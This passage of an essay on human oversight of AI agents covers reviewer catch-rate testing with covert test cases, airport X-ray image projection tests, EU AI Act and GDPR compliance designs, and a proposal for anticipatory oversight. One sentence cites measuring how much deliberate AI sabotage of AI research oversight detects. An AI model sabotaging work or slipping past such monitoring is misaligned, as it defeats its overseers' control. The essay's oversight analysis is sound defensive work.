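As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving individual actions to monitoring the agent. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users approve fewer actions. Anthropic's researchers concluded that rules requiring approval of every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". But the interruptions are weak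 evidence of safety, because a user may interrupt to change the task rather than to prevent harm.

### Measuring a reviewer with harmless test cases

Where a company does rely on reviewers, it can measure their catch rate:

1. It writes realistic requests that the reviewer should refuse, such as an invoice with a fraudulent change of bank account.
2. Software mixes these into the real queue without warning, and ensures that nothing happens if the reviewer approves one.
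3. The software records each answer and then tells the reviewer that the request was a test.
4. The company divides the number of tests refused by the number shown.

Suppose a reviewer sees 200 test cases and refuses 30, a catch rate of 15%. The standard error of this rate is √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, and an exact calculation gives about 10% to 21%, so the company can be fairly confident that the reviewer misses at least 79% of cases like these.

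A regulator would learn much more from that figure than from a log of several thousand approvals. Producing it also takes little of the reviewer's time. If the reviewer handles 100 requests a day and two are tests, the 200 tests take 100 working days to complete, but at 30 seconds each they add up to only 100 minutes of work.

The company should report two other figures alongside the reviewer's catch rate. The first is the share of legitimate requests the reviewer refuses, since someone who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate. The second is the share of test cases that the reviewer catches but the company's automated check would miss, which the company can find by running the same tests through the check. If the check would have blocked 24 of the 30 cases the reviewer caught, the reviewer adds only six cases in 200, or 3 percentage points.

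*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar figure for organisations that use AI to do AI research, the share of deliberate sabotage attempts that their oversight detects. It rates the feasibility as low to moderate because the test needs a safe copy of the organisation's working environment, which makes it much harder than planting a false invoice.

Airports already test people this way. The EU's 2015 aviation security rules, since amended, set standards for systems that insert images of weapons or bombs into X-ray scans of bags. The screener gets no warning, and each screener's results stay on file for at least 12 months. Separate software may clear simple images without a person, but it must not clear the test images. The national authority must regularly check that the tests are realistic and relevant, which helps prevent a company from giving its reviewers easy ones.

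Realistic tests are hard to make even with that experience. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate a sample of inserted images and found visual artifacts in 24% of them. A screener who learns to recognise the artifacts could score well on tests and still miss real weapons.

Testing reviewers can make them better at catching rare problems. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to search for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of ordinary trials. Participants found more of the Ts when the researchers added test trials with feedback. In a second experiment with two target letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the tests. If a company tests its reviewers only with changed bank accounts,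 they may therefore still miss duplicate invoices. Becker and colleagues also note that making people wait before answering had not solved the problem in earlier research, so a delay on the "approve" button may not help much.

### Which legal demands would accept each design

None of the five designs gives a company copyright in its agent's work unless a person also makes creative choices about the result. Nor can any of them replace the two people who must confirm a biometric match under the AI Act. The other rules vary more:

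| Design | Trading rules | US weapons directive | AI Act, Article 14 | Rules on solely automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits signed in advance | Accepted and largely required | Accepted, usually after senior reviews | Probably accepted if people can also monitor and stop the agent | Decision stays automated |
| Approval of plan and finished work | Accepted alongside limits | Semi-autonomous if an operator selects every target | Probably accepted if people can also stop the agent | Human decision if the reviewer assesses each case before it takes effect |
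| Restricted access and reversible actions | Accepted alongside limits | Does not replace senior reviews | Helps people stop the agent and reverse its results | Stays automated unless someone intervenes |
| Automated check with referral | Accepted alongside limits | Autonomous if nobody selects the target | Probably accepted if the risk in unreferred cases is acceptable | Human decision only in cases a person properly reviews |
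| Later audit of a sample | Useful but not enough alone | Not enough alone | Accepted only where the remaining risk is acceptable | Stays automated |

These are interpretations, and the reading of Article 14 is the least settled. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reads it as requiring both constraints outside the agent and informed judgment by the right person before consequential actions. On that reading, signed limits would be enough for a recruitment agent that rejects applicants only if it also referred doubtful cases to a recruiter.

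The rules on automated decisions provide the strongest legal argument for an approval gate, because four of the five designs leave most decisions automated. Those designs can still be lawful, though the EU restricts them more than Britain does. Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 of the GDPR appears to call for a gate, but that a well-prepared overseer under Article 14 of the EU AI Act may protect people better.

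### The argument that anticipatory oversight satisfies Article 14

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* develops signed limits into a fuller proposal. In its main example, the head of a research group has an agent that answers her email and schedules her meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Before it starts, she writes an agenda containing:

- what the agent should achieve;
- what it may and may not do;
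- considerations for cases that the rules don't settle, such as her duty to mentor students;
- conditions under which it must hand a decision back to her.

She later inspects the agent's work and revises the agenda. Suppose the agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a good reason, but most of them are with students, who tend to ask at short notice. She might have approved each refusal, and would notice the problem only when she looked at the whole week.

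The paper argues that people cannot oversee such an agent effectively just by reacting to its actions. Reviewing every action defeats the purpose of delegating, and reviewing only overall patterns catches some harms too late. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so some of it has to happen before the agent acts. The paper matches its proposal to the abilities listed in Article 14. Inspection helps the overseer understand and monitor the agent, and an agenda written as reasons helps her interpret its output. Revisions, automatic alerts and handovers let her override or stop it. The deployer would write the agenda, and the provider would have to build an agent that can follow it.

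This is a good argument that limits set in advance can count towards compliance, but a weaker argument that they are sufficient. Stopping an agent still requires someone to react while it runs, and the paper accepts that both kinds of oversight are necessary. Its matching also omits awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 lists. An overseer who checks the agent's work by reading the agent's own explanations could easily defer to them.

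Baum and Laux also require more than a signature for oversight. They treat limits that nobody can revise during a system's life as part of its design, not as oversight. Judging by the record of deployed agents, they say, such agents do not yet seem to meet the proposal's technical conditions. If a high-risk agent needs this kind of oversight and cannot support it, they conclude that firms should delay deployment, but they leave open whether deploying it anyway would breach Article 14.

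### Whether responsibility set in advance is too remote

The finance director signed her limits in January, and the fraudster's invoice arrived in June. She never saw the invoice and may not have been able to foresee it. Calling her responsible could seem like an empty formality, or a way to move the moral crumple zone from a clerk to a director.

The anticipatory proposal addresses this with an account of responsibility by the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, one of its authors. He distinguishes the opportunity to prevent a harm as it happens from the earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that kind. The director had the earlier opportunity, so she owes an explanation even if she did nothing wrong. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. She deserves blame only if she can neither justify her limits nor offer a good excuse. She might explain that she required a phone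 call for every changed account and that an employee skipped it. Her answer would be much weaker if she had never considered changed accounts despite warnings about this type of fraud.

This reply is persuasive when the person who sets the limits has real power over them. The director had weeks to choose her limits and could have ordered a better check. The case for holding her responsible is weaker if her employer dictated the terms or gave her no information about how the agent performed.

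Kiener's account establishes who must explain a harm, but not who must compensate the supplier or the company. The proposal assumes that one person supervises one or more agents, and says its analysis of responsibility needs further work for cases where several people share the task or the supervisor is an institution. In most companies, the director, the software team and the agent's provider would all have shaped what the agent could do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* holds that several parties can each be fully answerable, which avoids a gap in responsibility but doesn't determine whom an injured person should approach first.

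According to the paper, agendas and inspections can also become a ritual that satisfies regulators without changing what the agent does. Knight Capital's annual certificate had that weakness. The finance director could guard against it by making her authorisation expire every month. Before renewing it, she would read the latest audit results and have staff submit ten test payments that break her limits. If the software let even one through, she could refuse to sign until someone had fixed it.
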